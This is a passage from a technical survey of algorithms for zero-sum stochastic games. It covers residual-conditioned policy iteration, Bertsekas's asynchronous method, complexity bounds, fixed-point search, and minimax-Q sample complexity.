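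The algorithm starts from J = 0, so the good and bad states look equally attractive. Suppose it breaks the tie by choosing the bad state. The evaluation step gives costs of −1.25 for the good state, 1.25 for the bad state and 0.043 for the start. Now let the algorithm go a fraction t of the way toward these numbers. For every t > 0, the good state already looks better than the bad one, so T uses the other action and the tangent's prediction is wrong. The sum of squared residuals becomes

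ψ = 1 + 0.121t + 1.129t²,

which is more than its starting value of 1 for every positive t. No step is short enough, so the search never ends.

The failure depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie. If it had chosen the good state, its first evaluation would have given J*. The original algorithm of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak solves this game in two rounds because it takes the full step and then switches to the good state.

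Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumed a different starting point, a constant based on the largest payment, but Badger and colleagues give a second version of the game in which the algorithm fails from that start too. They suspect that avoiding exact ties wouldn't prevent failure either, because the algorithm might take ever smaller steps toward a point where T has a kink and never get past it.

### Checking every step

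Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which Badger and colleagues propose instead, keeps the fast evaluation step but checks its result. The user chooses a limit m on the number of corrections. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Solve the matrix games for the current J. This gives TJ, the residual r = ‖TJ − J‖ and the saddle-point policies μ and ν.
2. Solve the linear equations for J_{μ,ν}, and compute its residual.
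3. If the residual of J_{μ,ν} is at most αr, make J_{μ,ν} the new J.
4. If it is larger, but m applications of T are certain to bring it down to αr, apply T until it gets there and use the result.
5. Otherwise, discard J_{μ,ν} and use TJ.

In the example with m = 0, RCPI starts at J = 0 with a residual of 0.2. The evaluation step proposes 1, which also has a residual of 0.2. This is more than 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so RCPI rejects the proposal and moves to T0 = 0.2. It rejects the same proposal in the next two rounds and moves to 0.36 and then 0.488. At 0.488, the maximizer collects 0.5 under the saddle-point policies, so the evaluation step proposes 0.5. RCPI accepts this proposal because its residual is 0.

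RCPI can't cycle, because every round multiplies the residual by at most α. This holds for J_{μ,ν} because of the checks and for TJ because T is a contraction. The upper bound on the number of rounds is therefore the same as for value iteration, but each round takes more computation because it includes solving the linear equations and up to m extra applications of T.

The guarantee allows for small errors in solving the matrix games, but these errors have to be very small when α is close to 1. To find policies from which neither player can gain more than ε, each application of T must be accurate to within

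ε(1−α)²/(2α(3+α)).

For α = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.00000013.

The published listing of the algorithm also contains a minor error. It returns the policies from the last round, which are greedy for the second-to-last J, but the bound applies to policies that are greedy for the final J. Fixing this requires no extra computation, since computing the final residual already involves solving the matrix games that give those policies.

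### How fast the algorithms are in practice

Badger and colleagues tested RCPI with m = 0 and with no limit on m, and compared it with the algorithms described so far and two others. The first, partial policy iteration, is a form of Hoffman and Karp's algorithm that adjusts how accurately it solves the maximizer's problem as it runs. The second, from *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023), alternates between applying T and applying T_{μ,ν}, in proportions that guarantee convergence.

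The test problems included random Markov games in which each player had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 actions in each state. The small games had 20 to 100 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. The large ones had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. There were also three kinds of robust decision problem: managing an inventory, betting until reaching a target or going broke (gambler's ruin), and crossing a windy grid. The median running times in seconds were:

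| Algorithm | Small Markov games | Large Markov games | Large inventory | Large gambler's ruin | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI, m = 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 23.7 |
| RCPI, no limit on m | 0.3 | 2.3 | 84.8 | 54.3 | 23.7 |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.2 | 54.3 | 23.6 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 23.3 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |
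| Partial policy iteration | 0.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | 23,629.6 | 106.6 | 145.2 |

The dashes mark methods that exceeded the time limit on the large problems. Value iteration had a longer limit so that it could serve as a reference.

RCPI is about as fast as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm, so its checks add little to the running time. The older algorithm got stuck in a cycle on some inventory problems, which the medians don't show.

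Badger and colleagues somewhat overstate RCPI's speed when they write that it is several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent algorithms. RCPI was 110 times as fast as value iteration on the large Markov games and about 270 times as fast on the large inventory problems, but only 6 times as fast on the grid and twice as fast on gambler's ruin. On the small Markov games, Hoffman and Karp's algorithm took less than twice as long as RCPI.

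Gambler's ruin suits value iteration because the only reward comes when the gambler reaches the target. Each application of T spreads information about that reward backward by one bet. Evaluating the policy exactly at a state doesn't help until that information reaches the state. In inventory problems, each application of T takes a lot of computation because there are many actions and possible next states, so algorithms that need few rounds work better.

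The benchmark doesn't show how to choose m, since both settings took nearly the same time. It is also unknown whether any repair of Filar and Tolwinski's algorithm can keep its interpretation as Newton's method.

### Four operations in any order

In 2021, Bertsekas proposed another way to prevent cycling. His algorithm builds on the paired equations for J₁(x), the cost when the minimizer is about to act, and J₂(x,u), the cost once the minimizer has chosen u. The maximizer's policy ν(x,u) gives a reply to each u. The algorithm stores two more functions, V₁ and V₂, which it changes only when a player improves its policy.

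Write J̲₁ for the smaller of V₁ and J₁ in each state, and J̄₂ for the larger of V₂ and J₂ for each pair (x,u). At each step, the algorithm carries out one of four operations:

- **Minimizer's evaluation:** set J₁(x) to J̄₂(x,μ(x)).
- **Minimizer's improvement:** set both J₁(x) and V₁(x) to the minimum of J̄₂(x,u) over u, and let μ(x) be an action that attains it.
- **Maximizer's evaluation:** set J₂(x,u) to g(x,u,v) + α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) J̲₁(y), where v = ν(x,u).
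- **Maximizer's improvement:** set both J₂(x,u) and V₂(x,u) to the maximum of that expression over v, and let ν(x,u) be an action that attains it.

The order doesn't matter as long as each operation keeps recurring. (Bertsekas's formulas also contain the scaling number β from the paired equations. Rescaling J₁ and V₁ removes it from the operations, but the convergence proof needs it.)

Each player uses the more pessimistic of its two cost estimates, which is the higher one, J̄₂, for the minimizer and the lower one, J̲₁, for the maximizer. To see why this prevents cycling, suppose that V₁ and V₂ are both within E of the solution, that J₁ is at most E too low, and that J₂ is at most E too high. Then J̲₁ is at most E too high, because V₁ is, and at most E too low, because V₁ and J₁ both are. The same reasoning puts J̄₂ within E of the solution.

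If the minimizer evaluates a bad policy μ, the resulting J₁ may be far too high, but it can't be lower than an improvement step would have made it, since that step takes the minimum over all actions. The maximizer uses J̲₁, which leaves out J₁ wherever it is above V₁. Likewise, a bad policy ν can make J₂ far too low but not too high, and J̄₂ leaves out the low values. In the scaled version, each operation shrinks the errors in its inputs by a factor of 1/β or αβ. Once both players have made an improvement, the bound E is therefore at most max(1/β, αβ) times its earlier value, whatever policies they evaluated in between.

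In Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm, each pair of policies has its own fixed point (1 and 0 in the example). In Bertsekas's algorithm, the players' estimates move toward the same solution under every pair of policies. The argument doesn't need monotonicity, so it also covers equations that don't come from a sequential game.

In the example, start with J₁ = V₁ = 0 and let the maximizer improve first, then the minimizer. This gives V₁ = 0.2, and the minimizer's policy is to pay 0.2 in every round. Evaluating that policy exactly would give 1, but the maximizer's evaluation gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36 for this option. Further evaluations don't change this value, because J̲₁ can't exceed V₁ = 0.2. The next improvements raise V₁ to 0.36, then 0.488 and finally 0.5.

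Value iteration produced the same numbers, so the evaluations gained nothing in this game. Bertsekas acknowledges that V₁ and V₂ may make the algorithm slower than the version that can cycle, and suggests interpolating between the two, which makes the estimates less pessimistic while preserving convergence. Storing V₁ and V₂ also takes extra memory, but the computations are roughly comparable to those of an approximate version of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm, and none requires solving the maximizer's whole problem.

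The main practical advantage of Bertsekas's algorithm is that different processors can update different groups of states at different times, even if they receive each other's results late. RCPI, by contrast, solves one system of equations for all states in every round. Badger and colleagues' benchmark does not include Bertsekas's algorithm, so it doesn't show which of the two is faster, on one processor or many.

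## How much computation and data a solution takes

The running times in the previous section come from test problems, and other games may take far longer. A bound that covers every game depends on what counts as a solution, because some games have irrational values.

### Rational and irrational values

The version of the matching game that can continue only after a match on 1 has an irrational value, (√17 − 3)/2. Because such values are possible in games with simultaneous choices, we usually compute a number within some ε of the value, or decide whether the value is above a given threshold.

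In this game, it is easy to decide whether the value exceeds a given positive number c. The value J satisfies J² + 3J − 2 = 0, so it exceeds c exactly when c² + 3c − 2 is negative. The same question is harder for games with many states. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, and such a sum can lie extremely close to the number without equaling it.

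If a turn-based game has rational data, every value J*(x) is rational. Both players have optimal deterministic policies, and once these are fixed, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Gaussian elimination solves it using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which keep the numbers rational.

We can also bound the denominator of each J*(x), which lets us recover the exact value from an approximation. Suppose the game has S states and every stage cost and every product of α and a transition probability is a multiple of 1/q. By Cramer's rule, each J*(x) has a denominator of at most D = (2q)^S. Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so at most one of them is less than 1/(2D²) from a given approximation. With ten states and q = 100, D is about 10²³, and we need an accuracy of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. If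 α = 0.9 and no stage cost exceeds 1 in absolute value, value iteration from 0 reaches this accuracy in 1,035 rounds.

### Discount factors close to 1

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, which here is the number of digits needed to write down the game. Value iteration does not run in polynomial time. The bound on its number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1−α), where α is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.999999999999 has only twelve decimal places, but it makes 1/(1−α) equal to 10¹².

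If α is fixed in advance, this factor is a constant. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration for one decision maker then takes a polynomial number of rounds. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick improved the bound and extended it to turn-based games. For n states and m actions in total, the number of rounds is at most a constant times

(m/(1−α)) log(n/(1−α)),

as Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, report. With 1,000 states, going from α = 0.9 to α = 0.99 multiplies this bound by 12.5. The costs and probabilities don't appear in it, so giving them more digits doesn't add rounds. Algorithms with this property are strongly polynomial: the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how long they are.

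Two 2026 papers refine the result. *Algorithms for Linear Equations* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves the best known bound for policy iteration with a fixed discount factor by a logarithmic factor. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers robust decision problems in which each transition probability may be off by up to a given amount. These problems include turn-based games as a special case. For example, if two next states have estimated probabilities of 1/2 each and both estimates may be off by 1/2, nature can choose the next state, as a maximizer would.

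When α is part of the input, the standard versions of policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, list games built to force this for most of the well-known algorithms. For deterministic problems with one decision maker, Post and Ye showed that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule, which always makes the single change that looks most profitable, is strongly polynomial for every discount factor. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that the corresponding method for two players is not strongly polynomial, even without chance moves.

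There was nevertheless good reason to expect a faster algorithm. In 1992, Condon showed that the threshold question for turn-based games, whether the minimizer can keep the cost at or below c, is in both NP and coNP, so a short proof exists whether the answer is yes or no. The proof is a minimizer policy that keeps the cost at or below c, or a maximizer policy that keeps it above c. Anyone can check either policy in polynomial time by computing the opponent's best response, which is a problem with one decision maker. The hardest problems in NP are not thought to have short proofs for both answers.

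### What linear programming can and can't do

Linear programming solves every part of these games in which only one player has a choice left. If the minimizer's policy μ is fixed, the worst-case cost J_μ is the solution of

minimize Σₓ J(x) subject to J(x) ≥ H(x, μ(x), v, J) for every x and v.

J_μ satisfies the constraints, and by monotonicity any J that satisfies them is at least J_μ in every state. The matrix game in each state is also a linear program.

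Khachiyan's 1979 ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm was one of the two big open questions in optimization. OpenAI answered it on November 24, 2026, with such an algorithm. The one-player problem above can therefore be solved in a number of operations that depends only on the number of states and actions, however close α is to 1. The same is true of each matrix game, and therefore of each round of Hoffman and Karp's policy iteration, though the number of rounds can still be exponential.

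Why not write the whole two-player game as one linear program? Take the game from the previous section in which the minimizer can pay 0.2 and play on or let the maximizer choose, and call the maximizer's decision state B:

J(A) = min{0.2 + 0.8J(A), J(B)},

J(B) = max{0.5, 0.8J(A)}.

The minimum gives two upper bounds on J(A), and the maximum gives two lower bounds on J(B). The solution, 0.5 in both states, satisfies all four inequalities, but so does 1 in both states. We want J(A) as large as possible and J(B) as small as possible, but J(A) can't rise above 0.5 unless J(B) rises too. Maximizing J(A) − 2J(B) gives the correct answer, while maximizing 2J(A) − J(B) gives 1 in both states. Every turn-based game has weights that work, but they depend on the optimal policies, which we are trying to find.

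A 2025 reduction turns these games, including those with chance moves and average costs, into semidefinite programs, a class of convex problems that includes linear programs. The reduction takes polynomial time, but it did not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for the games, because nobody knew a polynomial-time way to decide exactly whether a semidefinite program has a solution.

### Searching for the fixed point

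A different approach searches directly for the fixed point of the contraction T, without considering policies. Applying T to a guess J shows whether the value at each state goes up or down, but the fixed point may not lie in that direction at every state.

Let d be the largest error of J, and suppose that J is too low by d in state x. Since T is a contraction with modulus α, (TJ)(x) is at least J*(x) − αd, which is (1−α)d more than J(x), so T raises the value in x. By the same argument, T lowers the value if J is too high by d. In the state with the largest error, T therefore always moves the value toward J*(x).

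Applying T may make the value less accurate in states other than the one with the largest error. Suppose that state A has cost 0 and leads to state B, where the game stays forever at a cost of 1 per round, and that α = 0.9. Then J*(A) = 9 and J*(B) = 10. If we guess J(A) = 8 and J(B) = 0, applying T gives 0 for A and 1 for B. The value of B rises toward J*(B), but the value of A falls although it was already too low. We can't tell from the output which state has the largest error.

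Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, build on their earlier result that an ε-approximate fixed point can be found with a number of evaluations proportional to the number of states times log(1/ε). In that earlier work, choosing the next point to evaluate took exponential time.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduced that cost. They keep a box that contains J*, with one side for each state, and repeatedly shorten every side by an eighth. Going from length 1 to one millionth takes 104 rounds, whatever α is. In each round, they have to find out for every state which end of its side is safe to cut. They hold half of the coordinates fixed and solve a smaller problem for the other half, then do the reverse. This gives reliable answers only if J* is very close to an end,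 so they repeat it on altered boxes and take a majority vote. For S states, the total work is at most

(log(1/((1−α)ε)))^(C log² S)

for some constant C. This is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows, but only as a power of a logarithm.

Also in October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on open problems in mathematics. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs hold, this was more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a group of papers on quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, the group covers deterministic games with average costs, the same games with chance moves, and mean-payoff parity games, which add a condition on which states recur forever. Quasipolynomial algorithms for ordinary parity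 games had been known since 2017. OpenAI's methods use the monotonicity of T, but Soleymani and Farina's method doesn't, so it also covers contractions that don't come from games.

The algorithm for average costs with chance moves takes any turn-based game with whole-number payments and rational probabilities and finds all the states whose value is at least 0. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives its running time as 2^O((log L)²) for an input of L bits, which is roughly L raised to a multiple of log L.

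### From quasipolynomial to polynomial

OpenAI's linear programming theorem doesn't cover two-player games, but Lu and colleagues adapt the search procedure from its proof to find approximate fixed points. The procedure assigns weights to a very large pool of "experts", each of which combines guesses about a few states. It chooses the next J so that the pool's total weight can't grow, whatever directions T then gives. Experts whose guesses fit those directions gain weight. The search can't end far from the fixed point, because the experts with correct guesses would then have gained more weight than the whole pool contains.

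The algorithm approximates J* within ε in time polynomial in the number of states and in the number of digits of 1/(1−α) and of 1/ε. In October, Soleymani and Farina had called finding such an algorithm a central open problem. They had noted that it would give polynomial-time solutions to Condon's turn-based games and, by known reductions, to turn-based games with average costs. An approximation is enough for these games because their values are fractions with bounded denominators, so the rounding argument from the start of this section applies. For Shapley's games with simultaneous choices, we can approximate the value in polynomial time, since each application of T only requires solving one linear program per state. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, accordingly lists a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games among the results of that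 month.

The algorithm is not a practical replacement for policy iteration. In Lu and colleagues' version, the bound on the number of evaluations grows as the 60th power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁸.

Lu and colleagues also give a strongly polynomial algorithm for discounted turn-based games without chance moves. It keeps a policy for each player, and the costs these policies guarantee bound J* from below and above. In each round, one fixed-point search improves both policies and halves the largest gap between the bounds. Every policy's cost comes from a path followed by a cycle, and the possible gaps between such costs fall into polynomially many narrow ranges of size. Halving moves the gap out of each range within a few rounds, so it reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds, regardless of how many digits the data have.

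Chance moves make this method much slower. Lu and colleagues remove one chance state at a time by replacing it with a final payment x, then find the x that equals the state's true value. They find it by running the solver for the smaller game with x left unknown. Each time the solver has to compare two quantities that involve x, they settle the comparison by running the solver again with a specific number in place of x. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time, and with k chance states the bound is N^O(2^k), where N measures the size of the game. This bound is polynomial only if k is fixed.

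For average costs, they choose a discount factor so close to 1 that every policy pair optimal in the discounted game is also optimal for the average. This gives the policies along with the values, which is useful because the average values alone may be of little help in finding the policies. In a discounted game, policies follow from J* by solving a one-round problem in each state, but *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that finding optimal policies from the average values is as hard as the original problem.

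### Why hard games are rare

Smoothed analysis offers an explanation of why policy iteration is fast in practice even though it can take exponentially long. It measures how long the algorithm takes on a game chosen by an adversary after a little random noise is added to the game's data. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2004 to explain the speed of the simplex method.

Loff and Skomra study deterministic turn-based games with n states and payments between −1 and 1, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation ρ to every payment. With high probability, a version of policy iteration then solves the game in time polynomial in n and 1/ρ. This result covers every graph, whereas their 2024 proof covered only graphs in which the two players can't trap each other in separate regions. They also prove the same kind of bound for a form of value iteration.

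The proof shows that noise usually removes near-ties. For example, a minimizer might be able to either pay 1 once and nothing afterward, or pay 0.000001 in every round. The first option has the lower average cost, but it is better in the discounted game only if α exceeds 0.999999. Policy iteration has a good bound when 1/(1−α) is moderate, but here 1/(1−α) would have to exceed one million. After adding noise with ρ = 0.01 to the two recurring payments, the chance that they still differ by less than 0.000001 is about 1 in 18,000. In general, with noise, a discount factor only polynomially close to 1 usually gives the same optimal policies as the average-cost game.

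Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, independently removed the restriction on the graph. They also bounded the expected running time. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound that holds with high probability, which does not limit the running time in the rare bad cases. Neither analysis covers games with chance moves.

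### Learning from observed play

All of these algorithms take the transition probabilities as given. Players who don't know them can estimate the Q-factors from play instead. Littman's minimax-Q algorithm, from 1994, starts with any table Q. After the players choose row i and column j in state x, incur the cost a and arrive in state y, it sets

Q(x,i,j) ← (1−η) Q(x,i,j) + η [ a + α val Q(y) ],

where η is a step size between 0 and 1 and val is the value of a matrix game. The only difference from ordinary Q-learning for one decision maker is that val replaces the minimum over the minimizer's actions.

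In the matching game with secret picks, where α = 1, the correct Q-factor for a match is 4/3. If Q is correct, the bracket is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 when the game continues and 1 when it ends. These average to 4/3, so Q stays correct on average, but with a constant η it would keep fluctuating. The step sizes therefore have to shrink, though slowly enough that the algorithm can still correct a bad start. For instance, setting η to 1/k at the k-th visit to a triple (x,i,j) makes Q(x,i,j) the average of the brackets seen so far for that triple.

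Littman and Szepesvári proved in 1996 that the algorithm converges for discounted games if the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. The players don't have to play well in the meantime. The reason for convergence is again contraction. If every entry of Q is within E of Q*, the values of the matrix games are also within E of the correct ones, so the average of the bracket is within αE of the correct Q-factor. As the noise averages out, the errors fall to little more than αE, and the same argument then applies to this smaller bound.

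### How many samples are enough

Convergence in the limit does not bound the amount of data needed. The simplest setting to analyze is a simulator that returns a random next state for any triple (x,i,j) we choose. We draw N next states for each triple, use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solve the resulting game.

Let the stage costs be known and lie between 0 and 1, so that J* lies between 0 and 1/(1−α), and let K be the number of triples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of N samples strays from its mean, with probability at least 1−δ every estimate of the expected J* at the next state is off by at most

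(1/(1−α)) √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) ).

Applying the estimated Bellman operator to Q* therefore moves it by at most α times this amount. By the error bound for contractions, the fixed point of the estimated operator is within another factor of 1/(1−α) of Q*. To get every Q-factor right to within ε, it is enough to take

N = α² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²(1−α)⁴).

With 1,000 states, ten actions per player, α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6.2 million samples for each of the 100,000 triples.

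This estimate is too high by roughly a factor of 1/(1−α). Hoeffding's inequality allows J* at the next state to vary over its whole range in every round. But the variances of all the rounds add up to the variance of the total cost, which is at most 1/(1−α)², so they can't all be that large. Sidford, Wang, Yang and Ye used this in 2020 to find ε-optimal policies for turn-based games with 1/((1−α)³ε²) samples per state and action, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. Minimax-Q can't match this rate because it includes ordinary Q-learning as a special case, and Q-learning is known to need samples that grow as the fourth power of 1/(1−α) in the worst case.

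For games with simultaneous choices, Zhang, Kakade, Başar and Yang showed in 2020 that solving the estimated game takes about Snm/((1−α)³ε²) samples in total, for S states, n rows and m columns. This is the best possible rate if the data must work for any stage costs chosen later. If the costs are known from the start, their lower bound has n + m in place of nm, which is 20 instead of 100 when each player has ten actions. In 2022, Li, Chi, Wei and Chen achieved the n + m dependence for games with a fixed number of rounds by using the players' current policies to choose which actions to sample.

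One might expect a robust game to require more data, since the players have to prepare for the worst transition probabilities near the true ones. It can require less. Suppose nature, on the maximizer's side, may move a share σ of the probability to any state. Let m now be the lowest value of J* and M the highest. From the cheapest state, nature can send play to the most expensive one with probability σ, so

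m ≥ α[(1−σ)m + σM].

Rearranging gives M − m ≤ (1−α)m/(ασ), which is at most 1/(ασ), because m is at most 1/(1−α). With α = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the values differ by at most about 5 instead of 100, so errors in the estimated probabilities have much less effect. For one decision maker, Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of samples per state and action is about

1/((1−α)² max{1−α, σ} ε²),

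again up to logarithmic factors. In this example, that is one twentieth of the number for the ordinary problem.
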